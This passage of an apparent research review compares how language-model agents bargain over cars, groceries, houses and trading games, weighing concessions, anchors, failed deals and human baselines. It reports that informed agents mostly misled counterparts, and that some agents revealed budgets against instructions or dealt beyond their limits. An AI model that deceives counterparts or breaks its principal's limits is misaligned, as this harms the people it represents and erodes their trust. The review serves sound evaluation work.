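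A $1,000 difference would be far too little to compensate many sellers. The seller in the trial quoted above would need about $18,400 to make up for losing its preferred sedan. Buyers could also have paid much more. If the five categorical terms shared half of a typical buyer's weight equally, winning a conflict over the interior would be worth roughly $10,000 to $15,000 to that buyer. These figures depend on weights that changed with every trial.

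The price comparison is the closest thing in the paper to a direct count of uncompensated concessions, because it measures the return directly and does not rely on the flawed own-gain formula. But it covers only returns in price. A seller who gave up its preferred interior might have gained a later delivery date or a larger down payment, which the comparison would miss. The sellers' low overall scores suggest that such gains did not make up for their losses, but the researchers did not match each lost conflict with changes in the other terms.

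Prices may also have been too rigid to respond to the other terms. In 123 trials involving a sedan, the final price followed the opening anchor, the first price anyone proposed, and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. If the price settles near that anchor whatever happens to the other terms, sellers cannot raise it much by conceding on one of them.

The instructions may also have anchored the price. Every agent's prompt included a sample offer with the note "interested in truck around $35k". That figure is exactly halfway between the lowest price the seller can accept and the highest the buyer can. If agents tended to copy it, prices would cluster around it and the comparison would show little difference, however hard sellers bargained. Cosentino and colleagues suggest that the models rely too much on numbers in the prompt or the dialogue, but they do not test the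 effect of this number.

### Counting the failed negotiations

When only the seller was informed, Qwen negotiations failed 22% of the time, up from 13%. Even the worst contract was at least as good as no deal, so each time a negotiation failed, both sides missed out on whatever they would have gained from a deal. The average scores may not include those losses.

The averages almost certainly cover only agreed deals. If the researchers had entered the 22 failures out of 100 as zeros, the mixture of zeros and high scores would have produced a standard error of at least 0.038 for the buyer's average, but the reported figure is 0.015.

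Counting each failure as zero changes the picture considerably:

| Qwen3-235B | Neither informed | Seller only informed |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, agreed deals | 0.650 | 0.719 |
| Buyer, all trials | 0.566 | 0.561 |
| Seller, agreed deals | 0.446 | 0.402 |
| Seller, all trials | 0.388 | 0.314 |

The buyer's gain disappears and the seller's loss grows from 0.044 to 0.074, or about 2.4 standard errors. This is the relevant comparison for a principal sending a Qwen agent to sell a car, because the principal cannot choose in advance to have only the negotiations that succeed. On these figures, giving the agent the buyer's priorities made the seller worse off without helping the buyer.

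The failures may also have affected which deals remained in the average. Informed sellers were given aggressive advice, and if those who followed it most closely drove their buyers away, the remaining deals would favour buyers even if no seller had conceded more than before. Suppose the nine extra failures had removed the nine best deals for sellers in the uninformed condition, and that scores follow a bell curve. The sellers' average would then fall from 0.446 to about 0.41, most of the way to 0.402. Removing the nine worst deals for buyers would raise the buyers' average only to about 0.68, well short of 0.719. Selection could therefore account for most of the sellers' apparent loss on agreed deals, but less than half of the buyers' gain.

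Informing the seller may not have caused the extra failures. The increase is only about 1.7 standard errors, and when the researchers reran the uninformed condition for their second experiment, 5% of negotiations failed instead of 13%. With DeepSeek, the failure rate went from 11% to 10% when only the seller was informed. If failures count as zero, the buyer's score with DeepSeek still rises from 0.570 to 0.639, and the seller's falls from 0.366 to 0.356.

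None of these calculations shows informed sellers gaining. For Qwen, the data are hard to reconcile with a gain of any practical size on agreed deals. The DeepSeek estimate is less precise, and a gain of up to about 0.06 is within the usual margin of error.

### Instructions, turn order and blank terms

Some of the conceding may have come from the instructions, which stressed reaching a deal from the start and became more insistent as the talks went on. From the sixteenth turn, if an offer was pending, the prompt added "CONVERGE toward a deal!" From the thirty-first turn, agents had to accept any offer above their reservation value or make one last counteroffer. An agent's reservation value was set by the worst contract within its limits, so this rule applied to almost any offer it could receive.

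Buyers read the same lines, though, and Qwen buyers mostly withheld concessions. Pressure to reach a deal can explain why both buyers and sellers conceded, but not why sellers did worse.

Turn order could explain this. In the excerpts Cosentino and colleagues print, the buyer takes the odd-numbered turns, including the first. If buyers always opened, they had the first chance to name a price and so to set the anchor that the final price followed.

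They may also have set the defaults, because from the second turn the system filled any gaps in an agent's offer with terms from the other side's previous offer. Agents had to reply in two or three sentences and could put a term in their formal offer only if they had mentioned it. To change a choice the buyer had named first, a seller had to use one of its few sentences to raise it.

The same rule copies the seller's choices into the buyer's offers, so it favours whoever names a term first. If that was usually the buyer, the rule would help explain why buyers won so many conflicts and why sellers' offers seemed to lean towards the buyer's wishes. This explanation is inferred from the prompts in the paper's appendix, and the researchers report no test of it. They could easily test it by letting the seller open half the negotiations and requiring every offer to state all ten terms. The DeepSeek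 trials don't test it, because they used the same protocol.

The scoring method explains little of the buyers' lead. If an agent's ideal contract can use its whole range, a price halfway between the two sides' limits counts as 40% of the ideal for the buyer and 33% for the seller. The gap is larger for delivery, but the down payment favors the seller. Across the four numerical terms, a halfway deal gives the buyer an average of about 5 percentage points more than the seller, while overall scores in the uninformed condition differ by at least 20 points.

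### Other contracts with more than one term

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) is a useful check on the Qwen sellers because the buyer made the first offer in half the negotiations and the seller in the other half. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, bargained over a supply contract with two terms, a quantity and a total payment.

When a model bargained against itself, buyers took an average of 70% of the surplus with Alibaba's models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. The experiment also varied how much each side lost by delay, and on balance the settings favoured sellers, so an equal split is not quite the right benchmark. Liang and Xu use Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers as a reference, which gives the buyer about 43% across those settings. Rubinstein's model assumes that both sides know everything, whereas in the experiment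 only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. That should help the buyer somewhat, but 70% is still far above 43%.

Qwen sellers also did badly against other companies' models. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the leading OpenAI and Google models, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller. So Qwen sellers' poor results don't depend entirely on the buyer speaking first. Liang and Xu did not test DeepSeek or the Qwen model used in the car sale. Buyer shares among the Qwen models they did test ranged from 53% to 91%.

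The contract also shows that agents can coordinate two terms well, in this case the payment and the order quantity. The quantity determines the total profit, and the payment divides it between the parties. Each unit costs 30 to make and sells for 60, and average demand is either 80 units or 40. With these figures, the most profitable order equals average demand. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max captured an average of 98.9% of the available surplus, excluding the cost of delay.

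Ordering errors do fairly little harm in this task, since a buyer expecting 80 units who orders only 70 still preserves about 95% of the surplus. The agents also knew all the payoff formulas. Even so, the older and smaller models GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash together signed contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, which means one agent went below its reservation value. The three leading models never signed such a contract.

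Agents were much worse at creating value when they had more terms to settle and could not see the other side's preferences. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, had five models negotiate apartment rentals, taxi rides, food deliveries and online purchases. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, all newer than the ones in the car sale. Negotiations were usually short, averaging 3.2 to 6.6 rounds depending on the model, and at most 8.2% ran out of time. But the agreed contracts captured only 57% to 67% of the maximum joint surplus.

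Compromising on each term of these contracts can waste value. Suppose each day of faster delivery is worth $10 to the buyer and costs the seller $4. Every day saved creates $6, so the best contract has the fastest delivery possible and a price that compensates the seller for it. Meeting halfway on the delivery date gives up half of that gain. Likewise, for every term that can vary between two limits, the side that cares more about it should get the limit it prefers and compensate the other side through another term. Contracts from Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to this ideal 21.2% of the time, the highest rate of the five models, and those from GPT-5.4 did so 14.5% of the time.

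Thinking about the counterpart helped here, as it had in the car sale. Before each message, agents wrote down an estimate of the other side's limit and tactics. When the researchers removed this step from Qwen3-VL-32B, its score for overall deal quality fell from 30.9 to 27.4 out of 100 in one-to-one negotiations, and from 23.2 to 17.5 in markets with several buyers or sellers.

The buyers' advantage appeared with only some models. On a 100-point scale that mostly reflects each side's own gain, buyers outscored sellers with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (45.6 to 37.8) and narrowly with GPT-5.4 (34.9 to 32.8). Sellers outscored buyers with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (34.6 to 30.7) and by a wider margin with Qwen3-VL-32B (30.8 to 23.1). The comparison with the car sale is loose, because many of the tasks had competing buyers or sellers, which shifts bargaining power. Still, these scores are a reason not to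 treat weak selling as a fixed trait of Qwen models, let alone of language models in general.

However, an agent can miss a profitable trade without giving anything away. An agent that holds out for a middling delivery date wastes as much value as an agent that concedes to it.

### Accepting the first offer in a trading game

*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) makes a further claim about passive bargaining. Its environment copies the economy of the board game Sidereal Confluence. Each player starts with the wrong mix of resources for its machinery, so it has to trade. Players negotiate freely in words and make binding exchanges, then turn resources into more valuable ones, for example three units of Energy into one of Hypertech. They then submit sealed bids for colonies and technologies, paying in a currency called Ships. Each player aims to finish with the most valuable collection.

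The players included GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Opus 4 and models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Some games used the same model for every player, and a tournament of 20 games mixed different models. In the single-model games, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did best and GPT-4o-mini did much worse.

After reading records of the single-model games, Feng and colleagues concluded that agents were polite but passive. In their main example, an agent holds a scarce Hypertech token that several other players want. It receives an offer, judges it reasonable and accepts at once, without making a counteroffer or asking what the other players would offer.

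That agent did not strictly make a concession, because it had no earlier offer to improve on. Its mistake was stopping too early, which could hurt the principal as much as a concession would.

The evidence is thin. It rests on the researchers' reading of transcripts, and they don't report how often agents accepted a first offer or which model played the agent in the example. They say they measured the frequency of counteroffers but give no figures for it.

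The design may also have encouraged quick acceptance. Each agent has a separate component for handling trades, which checks, among other things, that an incoming proposal leaves both sides better off. An agent that checks only this will accept any such offer rather than wait, because it doesn't consider whether a better one is likely.

The same records contain trades that look like giveaways. Ships have a listed value of about 1, yet GPT-4o-mini gave three units of Industry, worth 3, for a single Ship and considered the deal highly favourable. Claude Opus 4 offered two units of Food, worth 2, for one Ship and called this fair. Feng and colleagues think the models overrate Ships because they associate them with winning auctions. However, an agent that needs one more Ship to win a valuable colony might be right to give extra. The researchers present these cases as illustrations and don't estimate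 how common they are. In another of the cases, Qwen-Plus, by contrast, asked for resources worth 5.5 in return for one Ship.

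## Do agents give up too much when only the price is at stake?

When price is the only term, a seller who lowers it can't make up the loss on the warranty or the delivery date. The seller gains only if the buyer responds with a higher bid or the cut saves a deal that would otherwise have collapsed. A single transcript rarely shows whether a concession did either, because nobody knows what the buyer would have done if the seller had held firm. Comparing agents over many negotiations helps, because an agent whose concessions save deals should close more of them than a tougher agent does. If the agent that concedes more gets a smaller share of the surplus and also closes fewer deals, its concessions probably gained it very little.

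### Five models trading the same goods

Bergemann and colleagues made this comparison with five models from 2025: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model played both buyer and seller against all five, including itself, over the same 600 listings of consumer goods, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. In 400 listings, a deal could benefit both sides. In the other 200, the seller's reservation price was above the buyer's, so the right outcome was no deal. Neither side knew the other's reservation price. The seller named a price first, and the talks could last up to ten rounds.

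These are the sellers' results for the 400 listings where a deal was possible. The concession rate is the fraction of an agent's remaining bargaining room that it gives up per round.

| Seller | Opening price as a multiple of reservation price | Concession rate | Share of surplus | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.04 | 55% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.06 | 43% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
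| GPT-4.1 | 2.07 | 52% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.14 | 54% | 57.6% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.97 | 50% | 49.6% | 92.1% |

o3 conceded faster than any other seller, yet it got the largest share and closed the most deals. Its opening price explains how. Suppose each seller has a reservation price of $100 and moves at its average rate. o3 opens at $304 and cuts to $192, while GPT-4.1 opens at $207 and cuts to $151. o3 has given up twice as many dollars and is still asking about $40 more.

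Much of what o3 gave up as a seller was money that no buyer could have paid. For the listings taken from Craigslist, the sampling rules put the seller's reservation price at 37.5% of the posted price on average. At its usual multiple of that reservation price, o3 would open at about 114% of the posted price. No buyer in the simulation could pay more than 105%, so a seller loses nothing by coming down to that level. The amount a seller concedes is therefore a poor guide to how much value it gives away, and its opening price matters more.

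A seller can also do well by conceding slowly. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened at about the same level as the weaker sellers but took nearly as much as o3 by conceding more slowly. In the $100 example, it would be asking $120 after three cuts, and o3 would be asking $119. Gemini 2.5 Pro's firmness may have lost it some deals, since it closed the fewest of the five.

For buyers, how quickly they conceded mattered more than their opening bid. The first column shows how far the buyer's first bid fell below the seller's asking price.

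| Buyer | First bid below asking price | Concession rate | Share of surplus | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39% | 47% | 47.2% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 51% | 44.9% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% | 52% | 35.1% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 53% | 34.1% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 67% | 24.3% | 86.4% |

Among the five models, buyers that conceded faster always got less. Gemini 2.5 Flash made a slightly tougher opening offer than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, but then gave up two-thirds of its remaining room to concede each round and finished well behind both. Five models are too few to rule out other explanations, but their opening offers were too similar to explain much of the difference.

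Gemini 2.5 Flash is also the clearest case of concessions that gained very little, because it had the lowest deal rate as well as the smallest share. Conceding quickly should make agreement easier, so its low deal rate probably has another cause. Its negotiations as a buyer were the shortest, at 5.7 rounds on average, and Bergemann and colleagues link its cautious style to walking away more often. It seems to have conceded too fast in some negotiations and left others too early. As a seller, it did about as well as GPT-4.1, so it isn't simply a soft bargainer.

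The instructions for all five models recommended ambitious opening offers and progressively smaller concessions, so the results partly reflect how well each model followed that advice. Without it, the weaker bargainers might have conceded even more.

Sellers took most of the surplus in nearly every pairing, but buyers came out ahead in Cosentino and colleagues' car sale. Sellers named the first price here, and buyers seem to have done so in the car sale, so both results fit the idea that going first is an advantage. The size of that advantage depends on how the agent uses it. When each model sold to a copy of itself, the DeepSeek-V3 seller took 51.5% of the surplus and the o3 seller took 67.7%.

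### How much the first price decides

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, looked at opening prices more closely. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play 100 games against itself. The seller's cost was between 20 and 40 units, the buyer's value was between 60 and 80, and the seller always opened. To compare games, the researchers rescaled each price to its position between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. The rank correlation between opening and final price was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, where 1 would mean that ranking the games by opening price gave the same order as ranking them by final price.

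The rescaling probably inflates those figures. If every seller opened at 50 and every game ended at 45, a cost of 20 and a value of 60 would give a rescaled opening of 0.75 and a rescaled final price of 0.625. A cost of 40 and a value of 80 would give 0.25 and 0.125. The two rescaled numbers rise and fall together even though the opening has no effect on the final price. This is a concern because the openings did cluster at 50 and other multiples of five, regardless of the seller's cost.

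With or without the rescaling, buyers seldom talked sellers down far from their opening price, so the opening offer largely set the seller's gain. An opening of 50 is halfway between the average cost of 30 and the average value of 70, so a seller who starts there has typically given up half the surplus before the buyer replies.

Ríos and colleagues also widened the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's value from 10 to 90 units. Sellers got more than buyers when the gap was small, but buyers got more once it reached about 50 with Claude and 65 with Gemini. That would happen if sellers based their prices on their own cost, or on what looks like a normal price, and did little to find out how much the buyer would pay.

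When the researchers paired six models with each other, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one that tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a weak buyer, making it another model whose firmness depended on its role.

### When only one side knows the other's limit

Bargaining theory predicts that a negotiator who knows the counterpart's limit can take most of the surplus in a price bargain. The bag of rice costs the seller $1 and is worth $2 to the buyer, so a seller who knows the buyer's limit can ask for $1.95 and refuse to move. The buyer gains 5 cents by accepting and nothing by refusing, so it should accept. A buyer who doesn't know the seller's cost can't safely do the same, because a final offer of $1.05 fails if that cost turns out to be $1.20.

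Miceli-Barone and colleagues found the opposite with all five models they tested. Two copies of the same model bargained over cheap groceries and household goods for up to six rounds. In each round, both sides submitted a price and a message at the same time. If the bid was at least as high as the asking price, they traded at the midpoint. Uninformed agents knew only the range containing the other side's limit. Each figure below averages 80 negotiations and counts a failed one as zero.

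| Model | Seller's share, neither informed | Seller's share, only seller informed | Buyer's share, neither informed | Buyer's share, only buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.3% | 28.7% | 52.7% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.8% | 28.1% | 51.7% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.0% | 32.7% | 49.0% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.6% | 41.7% | 40.4% | 34.5% |

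Sellers' share of the surplus fell by 15 to 19 percentage points when they learned the buyer's limit, and buyers' share fell by 6 to 21 points when they learned the seller's. Failed negotiations can't explain these losses, because at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal in every condition. The effect is in the same direction as in the car sale, where telling the seller about the buyer's priorities helped the buyer, but it is larger here and appears in newer models.

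The informed agents got less than half, but not because they gave away their own limits. A judge model, GPT-5.2, rated their honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is a misleading claim, 2 is keeping quiet without misleading and 3 is being fairly open. Their average scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26, so they mostly misled the other side.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues think informed agents conceded towards an extreme price set by the uninformed side, but they don't report how offers changed from round to round. Elsewhere they say the uninformed side got unfavourable prices because it was trusting, which contradicts their own results.

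The informed side may have put itself at a disadvantage with its opening offer, before it conceded anything. A buyer who knows that the rice costs the seller $1 has no reason to bid less than that. A seller who doesn't know that the buyer's limit is $2 may well ask for more. In one of the printed transcripts, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller asked $3.20 for a loaf of bread from a buyer whose limit was $2.64. If the informed buyer bids $1.00 for the rice, the uninformed seller asks $2.40 and they meet halfway, the price is $1.70. The informed buyer then gets 30% of the surplus, close to the 32% to 37% in the experiment. If this explanation is right, informed agents do worse because they don't make unrealistic demands, which work well against a counterpart that splits the difference. The researchers haven't tested this, but they could by comparing first offers across the conditions.

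The instructions may also have contributed. The printed prompt doesn't tell agents to maximise their profit, and the rice seller's persona aims for "a modest profit". An informed agent can calculate exactly which price gives an even split. If it opens near that price because it seems fair, bargaining can only reduce its share. When both sides knew both limits, sellers got between 43% and 50%, so these models did tend toward even splits.

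Newer models can bargain much harder, at least when both sides have the same information. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) told ten models to maximise their own gains and had each bargain over a single price against a copy of itself. They scored outcomes from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal split. In the six-message version, some pairs knew only whether a profitable deal existed, while others knew both sides' exact price limits. Knowing the exact limits raised GPT-6 Sol's average from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. Grok's lower average could result from a 96–4 split in every negotiation, or from milder splits combined with many failures to reach a deal.

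Accepting 4% in such a game isn't necessarily a mistake. The last message can only accept or reject, so whoever makes the last offer can demand almost everything. The agent that gives way gets a deal in return, and 4% is better than nothing. Its counterpart behaves much as the theory predicts for an agent that knows the other's limit.

Erdogan and colleagues also found that agents conceded too little. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price, which they could not revise. When agents knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 achieved 97.4%. When they knew the exact figures, those shares fell to 64.1% and 62.1%, because agents demanded better prices and missed profitable trades.

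### Paying above the limit

An agent that accepts 24% of the surplus has bargained badly, but its principal is still better off than without a deal. If the agent pays more than its limit, the principal is worse off than without a deal. An agent may exceed its limit at the end of a series of concessions or through an error, such as losing track of the budget. These causes need different remedies, and the final price alone doesn't distinguish them.

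*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an early study, measured how often nine models went over budget as buyers or sold below cost as sellers when bargaining over electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the seller's wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over budget 11.8% of the time and sold below cost 7.9% of the time. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 6.3% and 5.8%. The other seven models went over budget between 0.4% and 4.8% of the time and sold below cost between 0.3% and 2.1% of the time. No buyer went over budget when the budget was at or above the retail price. Sales below cost were most common at the lowest budget, where no acceptable deal existed and the agent should have walked away.

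The 200 impossible listings in the five-model comparison are better evidence of why agents cross their limits. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its reservation price in 11.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3.5%. Bergemann and colleagues report averages over all five buyers of 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.7%, exactly one-fifth of those rates, so these sellers never sold below their limits to any other buyer. Arithmetic slips would have turned up with other buyers too. It seems more likely that o3 pressed the sellers into these deals, although it may simply have kept talking where other buyers quit, giving the sellers more chances to make mistakes.

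Later results are better, but the difference may not come from the models themselves. o3 and GPT-4.1 took part in both studies. As buyers, they went over budget at rates of 2.7% and 2.2% in the earlier study. In the later one, they broke their limits in 0.1% and 0.2% of the impossible cases, and about as rarely in the others. The rates aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different mixes of cases. The later study also made agents calculate their gain before acting and submit offers through a separate command, while the earlier one relied on GPT-4o to read prices from the conversation and decide whether the two sides had agreed. Some of the earlier violations could therefore be GPT-4o's misreadings.

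Some newer models still have the problem. Zhang and colleagues scored 13 models separately on rule violations, including deals beyond the agent's limit, and on the surplus they captured. The models differed on both. A firm can block deals beyond the limit with ordinary software that rejects such offers. Such a check wouldn't have helped Gemini 2.5 Flash as a buyer, since nearly all its deals were within its limit.

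### Overpaying within the limit

Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and the two Qwen2.5 models, acting as buyers, sometimes paid more than the retail price when their budget allowed it, even though both sides knew that price. In the conversations the researchers examined, this often began when the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it, despite instructions to avoid doing so. The seller then priced the item near the budget and the buyer accepted. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid in this way.

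Shah and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, as sellers, similarly often revealed their reservation prices early, against instructions. Whether buying or selling, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini tended to settle at the seller's reservation price of $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. GPT-4o-mini still had the highest rigidity score of any seller, because the score doesn't measure how much an agent gives up.

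These small models lost by disclosing information, so secrecy may be necessary for a good price. It clearly isn't enough, because the informed agents in the grocery experiment lost even while misleading the other side.

Zhu and colleagues also report that buyers with larger budgets bargained less. The average discount from the retail price was almost 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. Some of that gap arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to make a valid deal. A fairer test would compare a budget equal to the retail price with one 20% above it, since neither requires a discount.

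In the same study, the average discount was 6.1% when DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself. When GPT-3.5 replaced it as the seller, the discount rose to 17.4% and the average payment fell by 14.1%. Replacing the buyer with GPT-3.5 instead raised the average payment by only 2.1%. The researchers describe the seller as earning 14.1% less, but the figure refers to revenue rather than profit. If the goods had cost the seller 70% of the retail price, its profit would have fallen by almost half, from 23.9% of the retail price to 12.6%.

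## Do people concede less under the same rules?

An agent that gives up half the surplus falls short of a perfect bargainer, but it may do no worse than the person it replaces. People also concede without gaining anything in return. Mertes and colleagues cite research in which even experienced negotiators often accepted deals below their own limits. For a firm considering an agent for its sales, the natural way to judge whether the agent concedes too much is to compare it with an employee who has the same information and goals.

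A human baseline also helps separate a model's habits from the effects of the task. In the car sale, the prompts pressed both sides to converge, and the system filled gaps in an offer with the counterpart's terms. If people bargaining under those rules gave away as much as Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 did, the rules would be the more likely cause. Cosentino and colleagues' experiment had no human bargainers, so it can't separate the two causes.

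Negotiations between models also can't show whether people concede less. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes a Yale study of bargaining among five leading models, without naming the models or the winner. This is very probably the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, which has the same number of negotiations and models and a Yale economist as its first author. o3 did best in that tournament, but it faced only other models. AI models also made all the deals in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an employee market.

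### A trading game for people, models and programs

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play the same game. Three players each start with ten chips of each colour, with two, three or four colours in play. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1.

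Players take turns proposing to swap chips of one colour for chips of another. The other two players decide privately whether to accept, and if both do, the game picks one of them at random to make the trade. Players can't communicate except by making and answering offers. After nine turns, each player's score is the rise in the value of their chips.

The researchers recruited 216 people online. Each played two games and received $4 plus their gains from one of them. The researchers then replayed the games with the same chips and private values, using GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from May 2024. They also wrote a "Bayesian" program for this game as a third kind of player. The program keeps a list of values the other players might have and removes those that an acceptance or refusal rules out. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, so it chooses an even chance of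 gaining $2 over a certain 80 cents.

The table shows each group's total gain as a percentage of the most it could have achieved with full information and no player losing.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |

The Bayesian programs reached 74% to 80%. With two colours, GPT-4o's lead over people is about 1.3 standard errors, so they did about equally well. Prompting the model to draft several proposals and then choose one changed little.

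GPT-4o and the human players reached similar totals in different ways. People mostly proposed trades that would benefit themselves, and they tended to offer as many chips as they requested. Both language models tended to propose trades that would gain them little, and they proposed trades at a loss more often than people did. They sometimes offered far more chips than they requested, up to five for one. Other copies of the same model usually accepted a model's proposals. People rejected each other's proposals more often, so each trade they agreed on must have created more value on average.

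The chip ratio on its own is weak evidence of generosity. A player who values red chips at 10 cents and blue ones at 90 cents gains 40 cents by giving five red for one blue. The proposer's own gain is better evidence, since a player who proposes a trade at a loss would be better off proposing nothing. But a player might still have a good reason to accept a slight loss, such as buying chips to sell to the third player for more.

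Some of the losing trades the models proposed may also have been arithmetic mistakes. People saw on screen how each proposal would change the total value of their chips. Qian and colleagues describe the models as receiving their private values, everyone's holdings and the history of trades, so the models may have had to calculate that change themselves.

People conceded too. Some of their proposals would have brought them nothing or even a loss, although they were playing anonymously and for real money. Their average ratings of their own trading were between 5.3 and 5.8, on a scale from 1 (highly competitive) to 10 (highly collaborative). Many said they had tried to be fair.

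GPT-4o also tended to trade away its chips too early. In an example from the paper, a player swaps nine red chips for nine blue ones and gains $1.80. On the next turn someone offers ten blue for ten red, which would have been worth $2.00, but the player has only one red chip left. Similarly, the agent in Feng and colleagues' trading game accepted the first reasonable offer for its scarce token. Still, the first trade looks like a mistake only in hindsight, because the next offer could have been worse.

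The Bayesian programs bargained hard and still produced the largest totals, so tough proposals didn't waste the available gains in this game. But the other programs they bargained with accepted any trade with a positive gain. People often refuse lopsided offers, so the same tactics could fail against them.

### How equal totals can hide a transfer

A group's total measures how well the players moved chips to whoever valued them most. It reflects very little of the price they paid, because green chips are worth the same to everyone, so paying more of them only moves value from one player to another.

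Suppose a player wants five blue chips that are worth 90 cents each to them and 20 cents each to their owner. The trade creates $3.50 whatever the price. A generous proposer offers eight green chips, worth $4.00, and so keeps 50 cents of the gain and hands over $3.00. A proposer who trades chips one for one offers five green chips, keeps $2.00 and hands over $1.50. Now let two players each propose one trade of this kind:

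| Pairing | First player's gain | Second player's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two generous players | $3.50 | $3.50 | $7.00 |
| Two one-for-one players | $3.50 | $3.50 | $7.00 |
| Generous player, then one-for-one player | $2.00 | $5.00 | $7.00 |

Two generous players lose nothing overall, because each gets back from the other what it gives away. When a generous player meets a one-for-one player, the total is the same but the generous player's principal is $1.50 worse off. If GPT-4o's concessions work like this, they would reduce its principal's earnings only when it trades with a less generous player.

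A model can behave differently when it bargains with other models instead of a copy of itself. In the supply-contract experiment by Liang and Xu, Qwen3-Max never signed a losing contract when it played both sides. When it sold to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, it was involved in three irrational agreements out of 480. That is a small number, and they were the only ones in the cross-company negotiations.

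Qian and colleagues tested only groups made up entirely of people, of one language model or of Bayesian programs. Their results suggest that a person could profit from GPT-4o's generosity, but no person in the study negotiated with it.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same chip game, came closer to comparing people and models under the same rules. In it, 243 people played in groups of three with optional help from an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each person played three games, and in one of them they could let the agent take a turn for them. Players made this choice privately on every turn, so the same game could include both human and agent offers.

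Access to this delegate raised the surplus of players who didn't use it by 21.6%. Zhu, Thain and colleagues think this happened because the agents created trades that people would have missed, not because they gave away their principals' gains as in the example. They find that groups achieved significantly more in total when the delegate was available. The people who delegated also seem to have gained, although the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

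So the follow-up doesn't support the idea that others gain at the expense of the agent's principal, but it doesn't rule out that the agent concedes more than it needs to. An agent that creates a gain of $3.50 and keeps 50 cents of it makes both sides better off, though its principal could have had more. Settling this would require comparing how delegates' proposals and people's proposals divide the gain between the two traders.

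In the other two games, the agent only gave advice. People often changed or ignored its proposals and went back to the kind of trades they made unaided, and the group's total did not rise significantly. Zhu, Thain and colleagues regard this as a waste of good proposals. Some of those changes might have been worthwhile for a principal worried about being too generous, but the group's total can't show which.

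### Haggling over a house

In the chip game, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both leaned towards generosity. The small OpenAI models that Shah and colleagues tested in December 2025 didn't all lean the same way. These models bargained over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller could accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000, so an even split would be $230,000. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations. The human results come from an earlier experiment with the same house and limits.

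These are the median results when the two sides could exchange only numbers. The last two columns give the Concession-Rigidity Index, which is meant to be higher for more rigid bargainers.

| Bargainers | Price | Seller's share of surplus | Buyer's index | Seller's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,000 | 30% | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| o4-mini | $226,000 | 10% | 0.12 | 0.53 |
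| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.19 | 0.71 |

When the two sides could write to each other, people again settled at $230,000, and no model's price changed by more than $500.

The people did concede. A seller who drops from $240,000 to $230,000 gives up $10,000, but the first $5,000 of that was above the buyer's limit, and the seller still gets half the surplus.

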